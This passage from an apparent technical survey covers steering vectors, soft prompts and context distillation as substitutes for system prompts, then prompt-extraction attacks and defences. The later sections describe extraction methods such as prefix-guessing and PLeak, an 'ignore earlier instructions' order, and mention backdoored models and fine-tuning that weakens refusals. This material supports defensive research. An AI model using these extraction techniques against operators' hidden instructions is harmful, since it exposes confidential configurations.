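RePS vectors act at every position, including each token of the reply. A 500-token answer therefore gets 500 more pushes in the same direction, whether or not they are useful in the current sentence. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced the prompt-only steering vector (PrOSV), which adds nothing once the model begins to reply. Its main version acts on only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, at a single layer.

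The vector still affects the reply through attention. As a model reads a prompt, it stores data for each token, which later positions use when they attend to that token. PrOSV changes this data at four positions, and every token of the reply can draw on the changed data, much as it could draw on a written instruction.

The model can therefore compute each new token without a vector constantly shifting its activations. Bao and colleagues examined attention in a small Gemma 2 model that had been asked how to make a cake. When a vector was added at every position, the tokens attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and some attention heads almost stopped attending to the question. With PrOSV, the pattern stayed close to normal. The evidence comes from one question on one small model, but it offers a plausible reason why constant steering damages the reply.

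When Bao and colleagues applied the vector to the whole prompt instead of four positions, the concept appeared more strongly, but the replies were worse overall. They also train α together with v, so they don't have to search for a suitable strength for each new vector.

### Steering compared with prompting

AxBench measures how well a method can work a concept into replies to unrelated requests. In one training example, the request is to say which colours people associate with Christmas, and the concept is biochemical compounds. The target reply connects red with anthocyanins and green with chlorophyll. For each test reply, a judge model gives scores of 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5,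 and a single 0 makes the overall score 0.

The table gives average scores for three kinds of vector and for a prompting baseline, which is an instruction that GPT-4o-mini writes for each concept. The PrOSV row shows the version that Bao and colleagues trained on pairs of replies, as in RePS.

| Method | Gemma 2, 2B | Gemma 2, 9B | Gemma 3, 12B | Gemma 3, 27B | Qwen2.5, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
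| Written prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 | 1.060 |
| Difference of averages | 0.297 | 0.322 | – | – | – |
| RePS vector | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 | 0.947 |
| PrOSV | 0.803 | 0.905 | – | – | 1.102 |

Scores in different columns are not directly comparable because the judge tends to give longer replies higher scores, and the Gemma 3 models could write up to 768 tokens while the others could write only 128.

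Within each column, trained vectors clearly outscore those made by subtraction, but prompting remains hard to beat. On the largest Gemma model, the best RePS vector scored 1.269 and the written prompt 1.547. Vectors did better than the prompt on the smallest model, where prompting worked poorly. PrOSV's lead on Qwen is about what chance would produce, given how much scores varied across the 100 concepts.

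Results also depend heavily on how researchers train the vector. In the original AxBench tests, a directly trained vector with a fixed strength scored 0.024 on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma. Wu, Yu and colleagues raised this to 0.788 with varied strengths and more tuning, before changing the objective. Vectors from sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into thousands of candidate directions without labelled examples, also did badly in AxBench. But Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that a better way of choosing among the directions brought their performance close to that of a LoRA adapter.

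PrOSV's clearest advantage over other vectors is that it preserves more of the model's general ability. Without steering, the Qwen model solved 97.0% of a set of school mathematics problems. It solved 93.4% with a written prompt for the concept, 79.2% with PrOSV and only 6.9% with a vector at every position. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, accuracy was 74.0% without steering, 63.8% with the prompt, 59.2% with PrOSV and 39.2% with the vector at every position. The real loss of mathematical ability is somewhat smaller than these scores suggest, because Bao and colleagues marked a reply wrong if it contained working Python code but not the final number. Even so, PrOSV reduced accuracy considerably more than the prompt did.

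The mathematics inputs were about 1,000 tokens long because each included five worked examples. Qwen's steering score on them was 1.47 with the prompt and 1.08 with PrOSV. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, PrOSV scored 0.58, below the 0.75 for a vector applied at every position. Changing four positions seems to have less effect in a longer input, at least in smaller models, and an operator's system prompt often has to govern conversations much longer than 1,000 tokens.

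### From one trait to several

An AxBench concept corresponds to perhaps one line of a system prompt, and even then some instructions suit a vector better than others. Subbiah and colleagues tested 36 styles on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Bullet points, step-by-step structure, capitals for emphasis and a formal tone were among the easiest to produce, while rhyme, screenplay format and conditional expressions were among the hardest. A vector applies a constant push, so it can make every word more formal but can't single out the end of a line, where a rhyme is needed. Many of the vectors Subbiah and colleagues tested also had less effect on summaries and emails than on answers to general questions. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which a vector had the opposite of its intended effect on some inputs.

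To give two instructions at once, an operator can add two vectors:

h ← h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂

Steering vectors may interfere with each other when they are added together. Suppose the vector for short answers is (−1, 1), and we add it to the pirate vector (3, 1) from the earlier example. The sum, (2, 2), keeps four-fifths of the push towards pirate talk and none of the push towards brevity, because the two vectors partly oppose each other and the pirate vector is longer. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems in real models. The vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone had a cosine of −0.45, the same as in this example, and at one layer some trait vectors were 2.8 times as long as others.

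Researchers disagree about how well steering vectors combine. Subbiah and colleagues tried several methods of combining up to four styles, and with every method the styles became weaker as more were added. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that simply adding the vectors works reliably if each is applied at the right layer and strength. But its three attributes were language, conciseness and willingness to answer harmful requests, which probably overlap less than four writing styles do.

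Letting the strength vary helps a great deal. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, trained a small function, or gate, that computes α at each layer from the current activation:

α = w · h + b

Training changes only w and b. A gate can reduce the steering strength when the reply already shows the trait, and training the gates together lets each adjust to the others' effects. Gurgurov and colleagues combined a language with a behaviour, such as Polish with formality, in 126 pairings on nine models. Summed vectors of constant strength scored 49.6 out of 100, a written prompt scored 72.4, and the jointly trained gates scored 82.5. Two Llama models averaged 70.7% accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests without steering, 63.9% with the gates and 41.6% with the constant vectors.

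This is one of the few tests in which steering clearly beat prompting on more than one instruction. With three attributes, the gates also scored at least 80 on every model. But Gurgurov and colleagues trained the gates separately for each combination, so an operator who adds an instruction has to train them again. A production prompt also contains far more than two or three attributes.

### Conditions and exceptions

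Many lines in a production prompt apply only in certain situations. For example, a shop's assistant might have to approve refunds within 30 days, except on sale items, unless the item is faulty. A constant vector adds the same numbers whatever the customer asks, so any such distinction has to come from how later layers respond to those numbers.

*Conditional activation steering* puts the condition in the surrounding software instead. As *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes it, the operator makes one vector for a situation and another for a behaviour. The software measures the cosine similarity between the current activation and the situation vector, and adds the behaviour vector only if the similarity passes a threshold. In an example from *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), the software checks the similarity at layer 9 and then steers layers 10 to 15. The software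 also accepts lists of rules such as "if C1 then B1". An operator who wants to stop an assistant giving legal advice could set C1 to the direction that separates legal questions from others, and B1 to a vector for refusal.

An instruction with an exception has to combine conditions. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) replaces single directions with matrices, for which AND, OR and NOT have exact definitions. However, its experiments combine pairs of broad concepts, such as politics and sentiment, which are much simpler than a refund policy. A condition like "within 30 days" also requires comparing dates, and measuring similarity to a direction is a poor way to do that. Each condition needs its own examples, layer and threshold, so an operator with many conditions again has to maintain a list of written rules, in software instead of a prompt.

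### Whole prompts and tools

Instead of making one vector per rule, an operator might try to compress the entire prompt. Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation*, ran short instructions through Llama 3.1 and recorded each token's activation at layer 12. A small trained network gave every token a weight, and the weighted sum became a single vector:

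v = Σᵢ wᵢhᵢ

The vector v replaces the activation of a meaningless placeholder token at layer 2. In a test of 100 rewordings of one question about a company's industry, the word naming the topic usually received the highest weight.

The instructions were single lines, such as "Given a country, return its capital". On the eight types of task used in training, the model got 85.4% of answers right with the vector, 86.9% with the full instruction and 34.0% with neither. On three new types, it got 63.0% with the vector and 95.0% with the instruction, so the network had only partly learned to compress instructions in general.

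In another experiment, Ardoin and colleagues trained one vector to hold up to nine tasks, and the user's message gave the number of the task to perform. Accuracy did not clearly fall as they added tasks, even in a model with 1 billion parameters. A lack of storage space is therefore probably not what limits a vector to one trait. Dong and colleagues' single input vector, which replaced much longer prompts, also supports this. In both cases the vector has its own position, which other tokens can attend to. An ordinary steering vector shares its position with whatever the model is already computing there. Ardoin and colleagues suggest using their method for system prompts, but they did not test long ones.

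Tools are particularly hard to convey with a steering vector. A vector can draw on what the model's weights already contain, such as what it learned about pirates in training. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) points out that a tool's definition exists only in the text the model is reading, and that the weights have no direct record of it. An operator's private order-lookup function is one example.

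In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how far steering can control which tool a model chooses when its text prompt already lists the tools. They averaged the activations for requests that needed each tool, then added the difference between two tools' averages to switch the model from one to the other. With 15 tools, this worked for 56% to 78% of pairs, depending on the model. With 150 tools, it worked for only 20% to 25% on the three models they tested. Their main method acted at the last layer and changed only the first token of the tool's name, so it could not turn "get_weather" into "get_news", which starts with the same token. Steering also failed to set the values passed to a tool or change the output format.

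## How are instructions trained into a model's weights?

An operator has to supply a soft prompt or a steering vector every time the model runs. Further training can instead change the weights, so that the model follows an instruction with nothing added to its input or activations. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) introduced context distillation, a way to do this from a written prompt, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Their prompt was fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. It improved the model's behaviour, but it took up some of the model's limited input length and required extra computation.

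Training a model on the text of a prompt would have a different effect from giving it the prompt. Askell and colleagues give the example of a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model given the list as a prompt predicts that 64 comes next. Training on the list does not make the model predict 64 at the start of its next text, although it will quickly pick up the pattern if someone starts counting. Similarly, training on the sentence "Reply with a pirate accent" would mainly make the model more likely to write that sentence.

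### A teacher with the prompt and a student without it

Context distillation starts with two identical copies of a model. One copy, the teacher, receives the source prompt, and its weights stay fixed. Training changes the weights of the other copy, the student, which never receives the prompt.

To train in the pirate instruction, an operator first collects or generates questions that users might ask. The teacher answers each one with "Reply with a pirate accent" in front of it. The student then processes the same question and the teacher's answer, but without the instruction. The loss adds up the KL divergence between the two copies' next-token probabilities over the whole answer:

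loss(θ) = Σₜ KL( p₀(· | c, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ p_θ(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

Here c is the source prompt, x is the question and y₁ … yₜ₋₁ is the answer so far. The teacher's probabilities are p₀ and the student's are p_θ. Pape and colleagues used the same divergence for soft prompts, but here gradient descent adjusts the weights θ instead of a few input vectors. Cross-entropy on the tokens the teacher picked is another common choice, according to *RoDeL* (2026).

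The student model has to be trained without the prompt in its input. In *Generative Prompt Internalization*, Shin, Ji and colleagues (2024) also trained a model with the prompt always present. When they then removed the prompt, the model failed every task, presumably because it had learned to rely on the text.

Askell and colleagues found that distillation reduced toxic language about as much as the prompt did. Raters slightly preferred the prompted model in conversation, choosing it over the distilled one about 53% of the time.

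### Training a small adapter instead of the whole model

Most later methods leave the original weights alone and train a LoRA adapter. A model's layers consist largely of matrices that multiply an incoming vector x. LoRA adds a second matrix to a weight matrix W, built as the product of two thin ones. With the scaling factor that *MoEGen* (2026) and most other work include, the output becomes

y = Wx + (α/r) · BAx

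Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 numbers. With a rank r of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together, B and A have 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. Training changes only B and A. The operator sets α, which is a constant.

The product can also be written as a sum over the columns of B and the rows of A:

BAx = Σᵢ bᵢ (aᵢ · x)

Each bᵢ acts like a steering vector, and aᵢ · x sets its strength from the current activation. An adapter of rank 8 therefore adds eight such vectors at every matrix it modifies. Because their strengths vary with the input, the adapter has much more capacity to represent conditional instructions than a single constant vector does. After training, the operator can permanently add the product to W, which keeps the model at its usual speed, or keep the adapter separate and swap it for others.

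Pape and colleagues compared rank-8 adapters with soft prompts, training both on replies to the same questions. For prompts with a task and a style, the adapters' replies had a BLEU score of 40.9 against the source prompt's replies, and the soft prompts' replies had 40.3. For prompts with only a task, the scores were 53.3 and 55.2. The two methods reproduced the instructions about equally well, but the adapters took up about 328 times as much storage. Adapters also usually require changes to the software that serves the model, while a soft prompt just replaces the text prompt. The test used short instructions, so it doesn't show which method works better for a long list of rules.

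### From single instructions to agent prompts

In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) tested distillation on ten language tasks with an 11-billion-parameter model. The teacher received a task description and four examples, while the student received only the text to work on. On a measure of word overlap with reference answers, the teacher scored 43.4. The student scored 9.0 before training, when it had no information about the task, and 34.7 afterwards. Training recovered about three quarters of the prompt's benefit, with an input 11 times shorter than the teacher's.

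*Prompt Baking* (Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) trained a LoRA adapter with the KL objective, often in only five minutes. Its instructions included one to always be sad, and the trained models came within 8% of the prompted model's performance on new questions. When the prompts were worked examples for six mathematics, coding and reasoning tests, the trained models came within 1.4% of the prompted model's accuracy on every test. Stopping the training early produced a model that was only somewhat sad, and written instructions don't control the strength of a behaviour as directly.

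Shin and colleagues worked with harder prompts, 474 to 1,424 tokens long, that tell an agent how to operate a computer, browse websites or shop. They generated 1,000 user requests from each prompt and had one model play both the agent and its environment. The student learned to imitate the teacher's replies, write out the prompt, and explain why its own first reply should change. The resulting adapter matched the prompted model at operating a computer and reached 82% of that model's performance on each web task.

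Those percentages start from a low base. The prompted model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, completed only 25 of 144 computer tasks. Training by imitation alone led to 23 successes, and the extra training objective raised that to 25. The objective helped more with shopping, where the score rose from 35.6 to 44.5, compared with 54.2 for the prompted model. An operator who wants secrecy has reason to avoid this objective, since it trains the model to produce the text the operator wants to hide.

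In the same tests, a student trained on KL divergence alone scored zero. Shin and colleagues suspect that 1,000 examples were too few, because this training changed all of the model's weights. Bhargava and colleagues succeeded with KL divergence and a small adapter, which supports this explanation.

### Practising on the student's own replies

In ordinary distillation, the student learns by continuing replies the teacher wrote. Once deployed, it has to continue its own replies, which may start in ways that training never covered. For example, a student meant to talk like a pirate might open with "The" instead of "Arr". In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) therefore let the student write the replies during training. The teacher, which has the prompt in its context, then gives its probabilities for each token the student wrote.

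They also reverse the KL divergence, so that it averages over the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives "Arr" and "Ahoy" a probability of 0.495 each and "The" 0.01. One student gives "Arr" 0.98 and the other two words 0.01 each, and another gives each word a third. The usual divergence is 1.59 for the first student and 0.36 for the second, because the first gives "Ahoy" so little probability. The reversed divergence is 0.63 for the first and 0.91 for the second, because the second gives "The" so much. An operator who wants a pirate persona would probably prefer the first student, since the second drops the accent a third of the time.

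Ye and colleagues tested this with a prompt for answering medical questions and another for classifying harmful statements. On the medical questions, a 3-billion-parameter Llama answered 59.4% correctly without the prompt and 66.4% with it. Ordinary distillation raised this to 71.0% and the new method to 76.3%. On harmful statements, the same model scored 69.5% with the prompt, and 83.3% and 83.1% with the two methods. Both distilled models probably beat the prompted model partly because their training questions came from the same datasets as the test questions.

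### Learning a rulebook

Company prompts can be much longer and more complex than these. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, estimate that some policy documents for agents reach about 50,000 tokens. They generated artificial policies that required an agent to follow if-else rules, nested up to three levels deep, to complete a task. They then trained models on up to 30,000 correct, fully worked solutions, replacing the policy with a short identifier.

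With one level of rules, Qwen3-32B completed 82% of tasks with the policy in its prompt and 78% after training. With three levels, it completed 53% and 36%. Liu and colleagues narrowed the gap by having a language model sort the rules by type and write practice material for each. It wrote paraphrases and questions for facts, model replies for rules of conduct, and simulated cases for conditions. When Qwen3-32B trained on this material first, its success rate on the hardest rules rose to 47%. With only 1,000 worked solutions, however, the success rate was 1% without the practice material and 16% with it.

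Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model that processes both text and images. One of their policies describes 13 tools and 24 rules for using them. Steering vectors struggle with private tools because the weights contain no information about them, but training can add it. The model scored 21.5 out of 100 with the policy in its prompt and 54.5 after training on worked examples without the policy. The score rose to 81.1 with further stages, which included training on the policy text itself and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training reinforces the successful ones. Training the model to imitate its own prompted replies could hardly have achieved this, because it followed the policy so poorly when prompted.

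### Changing a rule

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when a rule changes after training by putting new rules in the prompt of a model that had already learned the old ones. The table gives results for Qwen3-32B on the three-level policy, with 30,000 worked solutions.

| Test | Policy in prompt | Worked solutions only | With practice material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
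| Some rules overridden | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Whole policy replaced | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Questions about the policy | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| General instructions | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

The trained models mostly failed to adopt the new rules, and their recall of the policy got worse. When they were trained on the practice material, their score on questions about the policy fell from 0.59 to 0.13 as the number of worked solutions rose from 1,000 to 30,000, while their success at the tasks improved. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra training ingrained ways of solving particular tasks instead of an understanding of the rules.

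Some trained models adapt better to changed rules. The best model that Wang and colleagues trained on a text-only policy made the right decision 77.8% of the time under the original rules and 59.4% under changed ones. For a policy that included example images, the best model did equally well under both sets of rules. Reinforcement learning may explain this adaptability, since models trained only on worked examples scored far lower under the changed rules.

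Retraining is more dependable, but the result depends on the training data. Snell and colleagues trained a model to perform one of four tasks when it was given that task's number, then reassigned the numbers among the tasks and trained it again. When each number always appeared with its own kind of text, the model mostly chose the task based on the text instead of the number. Mixing the texts during training fixed this, and the model performed the newly assigned tasks with 70% accuracy.

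Even restoring the original prompt can make a model perform worse. *When Context Returns* (2026) reports 14 combinations of model and task in which researchers trained in a prompt or other guidance and then put the text back. In eight of them, accuracy fell, and the model often missed questions it had answered correctly before the text was restored. One of Wang and colleagues' models dropped from 65.9% to 35.2% when the policy returned to its prompt. However, Bhargava and colleagues found that repeating a trained-in prompt improved results on several tests, so an operator would need to check each case.

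### Effects on everything else

A soft prompt affects the model only while it is in the input, but a change to the weights can damage unrelated abilities. The amount of damage depends on how the operator trains the model. Bhargava and colleagues tested each trained model on the other benchmarks and found that accuracy fell by 3.4% at most. Ye and colleagues trained a model to classify harmful statements and then tested it on medical questions. It scored about four points lower after ordinary distillation than after their own method. Wang and colleagues found that the simpler methods considerably weakened general reasoning when the tool policy came with few examples, but not when it came with many.

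Weakened refusals are a more serious worry. Pape and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning unintentionally undid a model's safety training or encouraged it to make things up. They did not test their own adapters for either problem. An operator who trains in a harmless persona should therefore check that the model still refuses dangerous requests.

### What the operator saves

In return, the prompt no longer has to be included in every request. Wang and colleagues note that a typical user query has 50 to 200 tokens, so a long policy can make up nearly all of the input. Removing their policy from the prompt cut the number of prompt tokens by up to 93.9% and the time to process the input by up to 85.7%. Liu and colleagues shortened the input by up to 97.3%.

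Training a prompt into the weights saves less computation when a service caches the prompt, which means storing the results of processing it for reuse. It still saves some, because a model using a cached prompt has to attend to those stored results for each new token. In a five-turn shopping conversation with a cached prompt of more than 1,200 tokens, Shin and colleagues found that their adapter needed 39% less computation and reduced waiting time by 17%. Generating the training data took up to an hour on four graphics processors, and training took about three hours on one. This preparation is worthwhile for a busy service with a stable prompt, but much less so for one whose prompt changes every week.

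### Making the update without training each time

Newer methods try to remove this cost. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) calculates an update from the changes that an instruction makes inside the model. For each layer, it looks for a matrix M that minimises

‖Ma − W·dz‖² + ρ‖M‖²

where a holds the layer's inputs over a batch of replies and dz is the shift in those inputs that the instruction causes. Adding M to W then gives roughly the output that the instruction would have produced. The second term keeps M small, so that it doesn't fit those particular replies too closely.

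A hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network, can turn instructions into weights in a single pass. In *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), a language model reads a text, and a generator turns the resulting activations into a LoRA adapter. The same language model then answers questions about the text using the adapter, without seeing the text again. Training uses errors in the answers to update only the generator. After training on many texts, the generator can produce an adapter for a new text immediately. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn and colleagues (2026) train such a network to perform context distillation, and they consider permanent safety instructions a natural use.

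This could make rules much easier to change, because an operator can store and edit them as ordinary text and generate the adapter only when needed (*vSFT*, 2026). Storing a separate adapter for every text becomes impractical as texts accumulate, so Yang, Kang and colleagues (*Latent Merger*, 2026) looked for ways to combine several texts in one adapter. They found that merging the hypernetwork's internal representations of the texts and then generating one adapter from the result worked better than merging finished adapters. They tested this on knowledge from documents, which is easier to combine than rules that may conflict.

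AI models can also write the update themselves. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), a model received sixteen worked solutions and a bare prompt, and had to design a weight change that made the bare prompt work. The researchers later compared the effects of its updates with that of a trigger phrase they had not told it about. The closest match, a rank-one update to a single matrix, shifted the activations in almost the same direction as the phrase, with a cosine of 0.95 at every layer it reached.

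## Can a user get hidden instructions out by asking or watching?

A customer with black-box access can ask a model for its instructions or infer them from its ordinary replies. Asking still works well when the instructions are text. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a study of 14,904 custom GPTs that found 92.2% of them vulnerable to prompt extraction. Soft prompts, steering vectors and changed weights contain no hidden sentence to copy, but the model might still be able to describe its instruction, and its replies are still evidence of what that instruction is.

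### Questioning a model that has a soft prompt

Pape and colleagues attacked their soft prompts with the 105 queries that Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito had used on text prompts. They sampled five replies to each query and used a classifier to pick the ones most likely to contain the prompt. The model had no instruction to keep anything secret. With the text pirate prompt, an average of 15.5 of the 105 attacks produced an exact match and about 27 an approximate one. Of the text prompts, the one to stutter was the hardest to extract, with 2.5 exact and 11.5 approximate matches. With soft prompts, no attack produced an exact or approximate match for any of the seven styles. Lowering the threshold for an approximate match from 90% of the prompt to 50% produced one match, a reply that contained the word "poetic" but none of the instructions.

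These measures count shared words, so they are a poor test for leaks of a prompt that has no words. Suppose the source prompt is "Reply with a pirate accent" and the model answers "My orders are to talk like a pirate". The answer reveals the whole instruction but shares only "a pirate" with it, or 40% of its words, which falls below even the looser threshold. Nayan and colleagues count a reconstruction with the same meaning as a leak, which is the kind of leak to expect from a soft prompt.

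Zhuang and colleagues showed that counting matching words can miss leaked prompts. They had a large Llama model rewrite source prompts in strange wording, gave the rewritten text to a smaller Llama model with no other protection, and ran their attacks on it. None of the original prompts counted as leaked under the approximate-match measure, but 80% to 100% did under a measure based on meaning, depending on the task.

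That measure, Semantic-Match, works sentence by sentence. For each sentence s in the source prompt, an embedding model finds the most similar sentence s* in the attacker's guess. A second model then judges whether each sentence implies the other. The prompt counts as leaked if, for at least one sentence,

s implies s*, s* implies s, and cos(s, s*) ≥ 0.4

One matching sentence is enough, so a prompt can count as leaked when most of it is still secret.

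Zhuang and colleagues tested ProxyPrompt, their soft prompt with a trained-in decoy, against 193 queries from four earlier studies. These included requests in other languages and requests hidden in a Python dictionary. Measured by Semantic-Match, ProxyPrompt protected 94.70% of the 264 configurations. The best existing defence, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito's five-word filter, protected 42.80%. The filter also blocked many legitimate replies. On mathematics, it cut the 8-billion-parameter Llama's performance to 5% of normal, presumably because correct solutions repeat phrases from the worked example in the prompt.

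They also tested a version that has no decoy and is similar to Pape and colleagues' method. It had no approximate matches, but protected only 81.06% of configurations when they scored for meaning. The table shows the number of leaks for each task.

| Task in the source prompt | Configurations | Leaks, imitation only | Leaks, with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve mathematics problems | 24 | 3 | 0 |
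| Play a role | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge grammar | 60 | 17 | 1 |
| Judge sentiment | 60 | 26 | 12 |
| Judge whether a text answers a question | 60 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 264 | 50 | 14 |

The 14 remaining leaks revealed only the general purpose of the prompt. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that a soft prompt may have to retain this information to work, and that the purpose is often not confidential. For example, a user who submits a film review and gets back "positive" can already tell that the prompt is for classifying sentiment.

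The figure of 94.70% may still be somewhat too high. The simulated attacker keeps only one of the replies to an attack, the one with the highest estimated share of the prompt's original tokens, whereas a human attacker would read more than one. The simulated attacker could therefore discard a reply that described the instructions well in other words and keep one that happened to repeat a few of the original tokens.

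The recovered text was of limited use to the attacker. Zhuang and colleagues combined the extracted sentences closest to the original and used them as a new prompt. Performance fell markedly on the classification tasks, but less on role-play and mathematics, where most of the task is already clear from the user's question. The stolen prompts performed even worse when the decoy was changed to an instruction to refuse every request.

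They also tried random sequences of three attack queries, which produced leaks in only 3 of the 264 configurations, although one configuration also failed the 90% word test, a failure no single query had caused. But a random sequence is not much like a planned conversation. In the only adaptive test, GPT-4.1-mini questioned one application, the HuggingChat image generator, for ten rounds. It was told to begin with general questions and never to request the whole prompt directly. No sentence matched in meaning, and the average similarity between sentences was 0.49, against 0.45 for the fixed queries. That result is encouraging, but it covers only one application and one fairly small attacker. An attack like ExtraHerO, which pursues each section of a prompt in turn, would be a much harder test.

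### Questioning a model that has a steering vector

Steering vectors are also attractive for keeping instructions secret. When Wu and colleagues tested written prompts as a safeguard against long jailbreak attempts, Gemma 3 often repeated the prompt before answering. They recommended steering vectors where revealing the prompt is a concern, but left the problem for later work.

*You Can't Steal Nothing* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces SysVec, which turns a whole system prompt into one steering vector. They trained the vector to make replies written with the prompt more probable and replies written without the prompt less probable. The prompts came from five custom GPTs, including a Dungeons & Dragons game master and a teacher of Stoic philosophy.

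In one extraction attack, the attacker guesses how the system prompt begins, for example "You are ChatGPT", and asks the model to output everything from that point on. This avoids words such as "ignore" and "repeat", which models have learned to associate with attacks. The method extracted text prompts from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

GPT-4o then rated each extracted prompt from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real one. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the new attack combined with an order to ignore earlier instructions scored 8.43 against the text prompt and 3.56 against the vector. Cao and colleagues report scores between 1.20 and 3.73 for the vector across three models and ten attacks. They give no score for a model with neither prompt nor vector, so it's unclear whether 3.56 reflects a partial leak or what a generic guess would score.

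The results of an attack called PLeak suggest that some meaning does get out. PLeak sends several queries and keeps the longest string that the replies have in common. This usually helps against a written prompt, because the true text is the same every time, but it gave little or no benefit against SysVec. Cao and colleagues explain that the replies varied in wording but were similar in meaning. An attacker who compared meanings instead of characters could exploit that similarity.

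### Guarding a written prompt with a soft prompt

*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* compared these methods on 50 system prompts from public collections. It used 200 attack queries for each model and about 100 ordinary queries for each prompt. It also introduced AREA, which keeps the written prompt and uses a soft prompt only to protect it. The scores in the table are all for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A judge model assigned them on a scale of 1 to 10.

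| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Quality of ordinary replies | Function preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text with a line forbidding disclosure | 6.14 | 7.64 | 7.32 |
| Soft prompt replacing the text (Pape and colleagues) | 1.12 | 5.34 | 5.16 |
| Steering vector replacing the text (Cao and colleagues) | 1.11 | 4.36 | 5.58 |
| Text guarded by a soft prompt (AREA) | 1.40 | 7.13 | 6.87 |

Both replacements leak almost nothing on this scale, where 1 is the lowest possible score. But they also lose much more of the prompt's effect than their developers found. Cao and colleagues, for example, reported that SysVec's replies were nearly as good as those produced with a text prompt. The results probably differ because real prompts contain many behaviours that a finite set of training questions doesn't cover. This loss also complicates the secrecy result, because a vector that carries less of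 an instruction has less of it to leak.

AREA starts from a finding about attention. When an attack succeeds, the model's attention is already mostly on the attacker's query as it generates the first token of the reply, and the line forbidding disclosure gets very little. When an attack fails, attention is more balanced. This is a correlation, but it suggested a remedy. AREA inserts trained vectors directly after the defensive line, and the training loss has three weighted parts:

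loss = λ₁ · L(attention) + λ₂ · L(refusal) + λ₃ · L(ordinary replies)

L(attention) = −log( A_def / A_user )

Here A_def is the average attention that the first token of the reply pays to each token of the defensive line, and A_user is the same for the user's query. If these are 0.01 and 0.04, the attention term is 1.39. It is zero when they are equal and negative when the defensive line gets more attention. The refusal term rewards the model for answering 20 sample attacks with a fixed refusal sentence. The last term is a KL divergence that keeps ordinary replies close to those the model gave before the operator added a defence. Training took about 9 minutes for each prompt, compared with 39 for Pape and colleagues' method and 30 for SysVec, since the vectors don't have to encode the prompt's content.

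The adaptive tests of AREA were more demanding than ProxyPrompt's. In one test, an attacker model rewrote its queries over many rounds, using only the replies it could see. Leakage rose slightly but stayed well below that of an undefended prompt. Another test selected the queries whose results were closest to the true prompt, which is help no outsider would have. After 90 rounds, similarity in meaning to the true prompt reached about 0.67, mostly through paraphrases and general restatements. Giving less weight to ordinary replies during training restored some protection.

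AREA therefore keeps nearly all the usefulness of a text prompt, but the prompt is still in the model's input, so an attack that gets past the guard can obtain the real rules. With a soft prompt or a steering vector, a successful attacker gets at most the model's description of its own behaviour.

### Can a model report an influence that isn't text?

The quality of such descriptions depends on what a model can report about itself, and models can sometimes report quite a lot about behaviour trained into their weights. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as taking economic risks or writing insecure code. The training data contained no descriptions of the behaviour, but the models could still describe it. For example, one trained to write insecure code said that its code was insecure. Some models could also tell that they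 had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, but by default they could not state the trigger.

A user who asks a model with a fine-tuned instruction about its habits may therefore get a truthful answer, at least about broad habits. Detailed rules seem harder for a model to report. For instance, Liu and colleagues' models could follow a trained-in policy but could answer few questions about it.

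Steering vectors differ because they change the model's computation as it runs. Jack Lindsey injected vectors into Anthropic's Claude models and found that the models detected them unreliably (Lindsey, 2025, cited in Fonseca Rivera and Africa, *Steering Awareness*, 2025). A later study of open models found traces of detection in the activations, but the final layers suppressed those traces.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa asked whether training could make detection reliable. They made a vector for each of 500 concepts, such as "London", and added it to one token of the prompt about two-thirds of the way through the layers. They then used LoRA adapters to train seven models to report whether an injection had occurred and name the concept. The training data also included cases with no injection, random vectors, and prompts that suggested the wrong concept.

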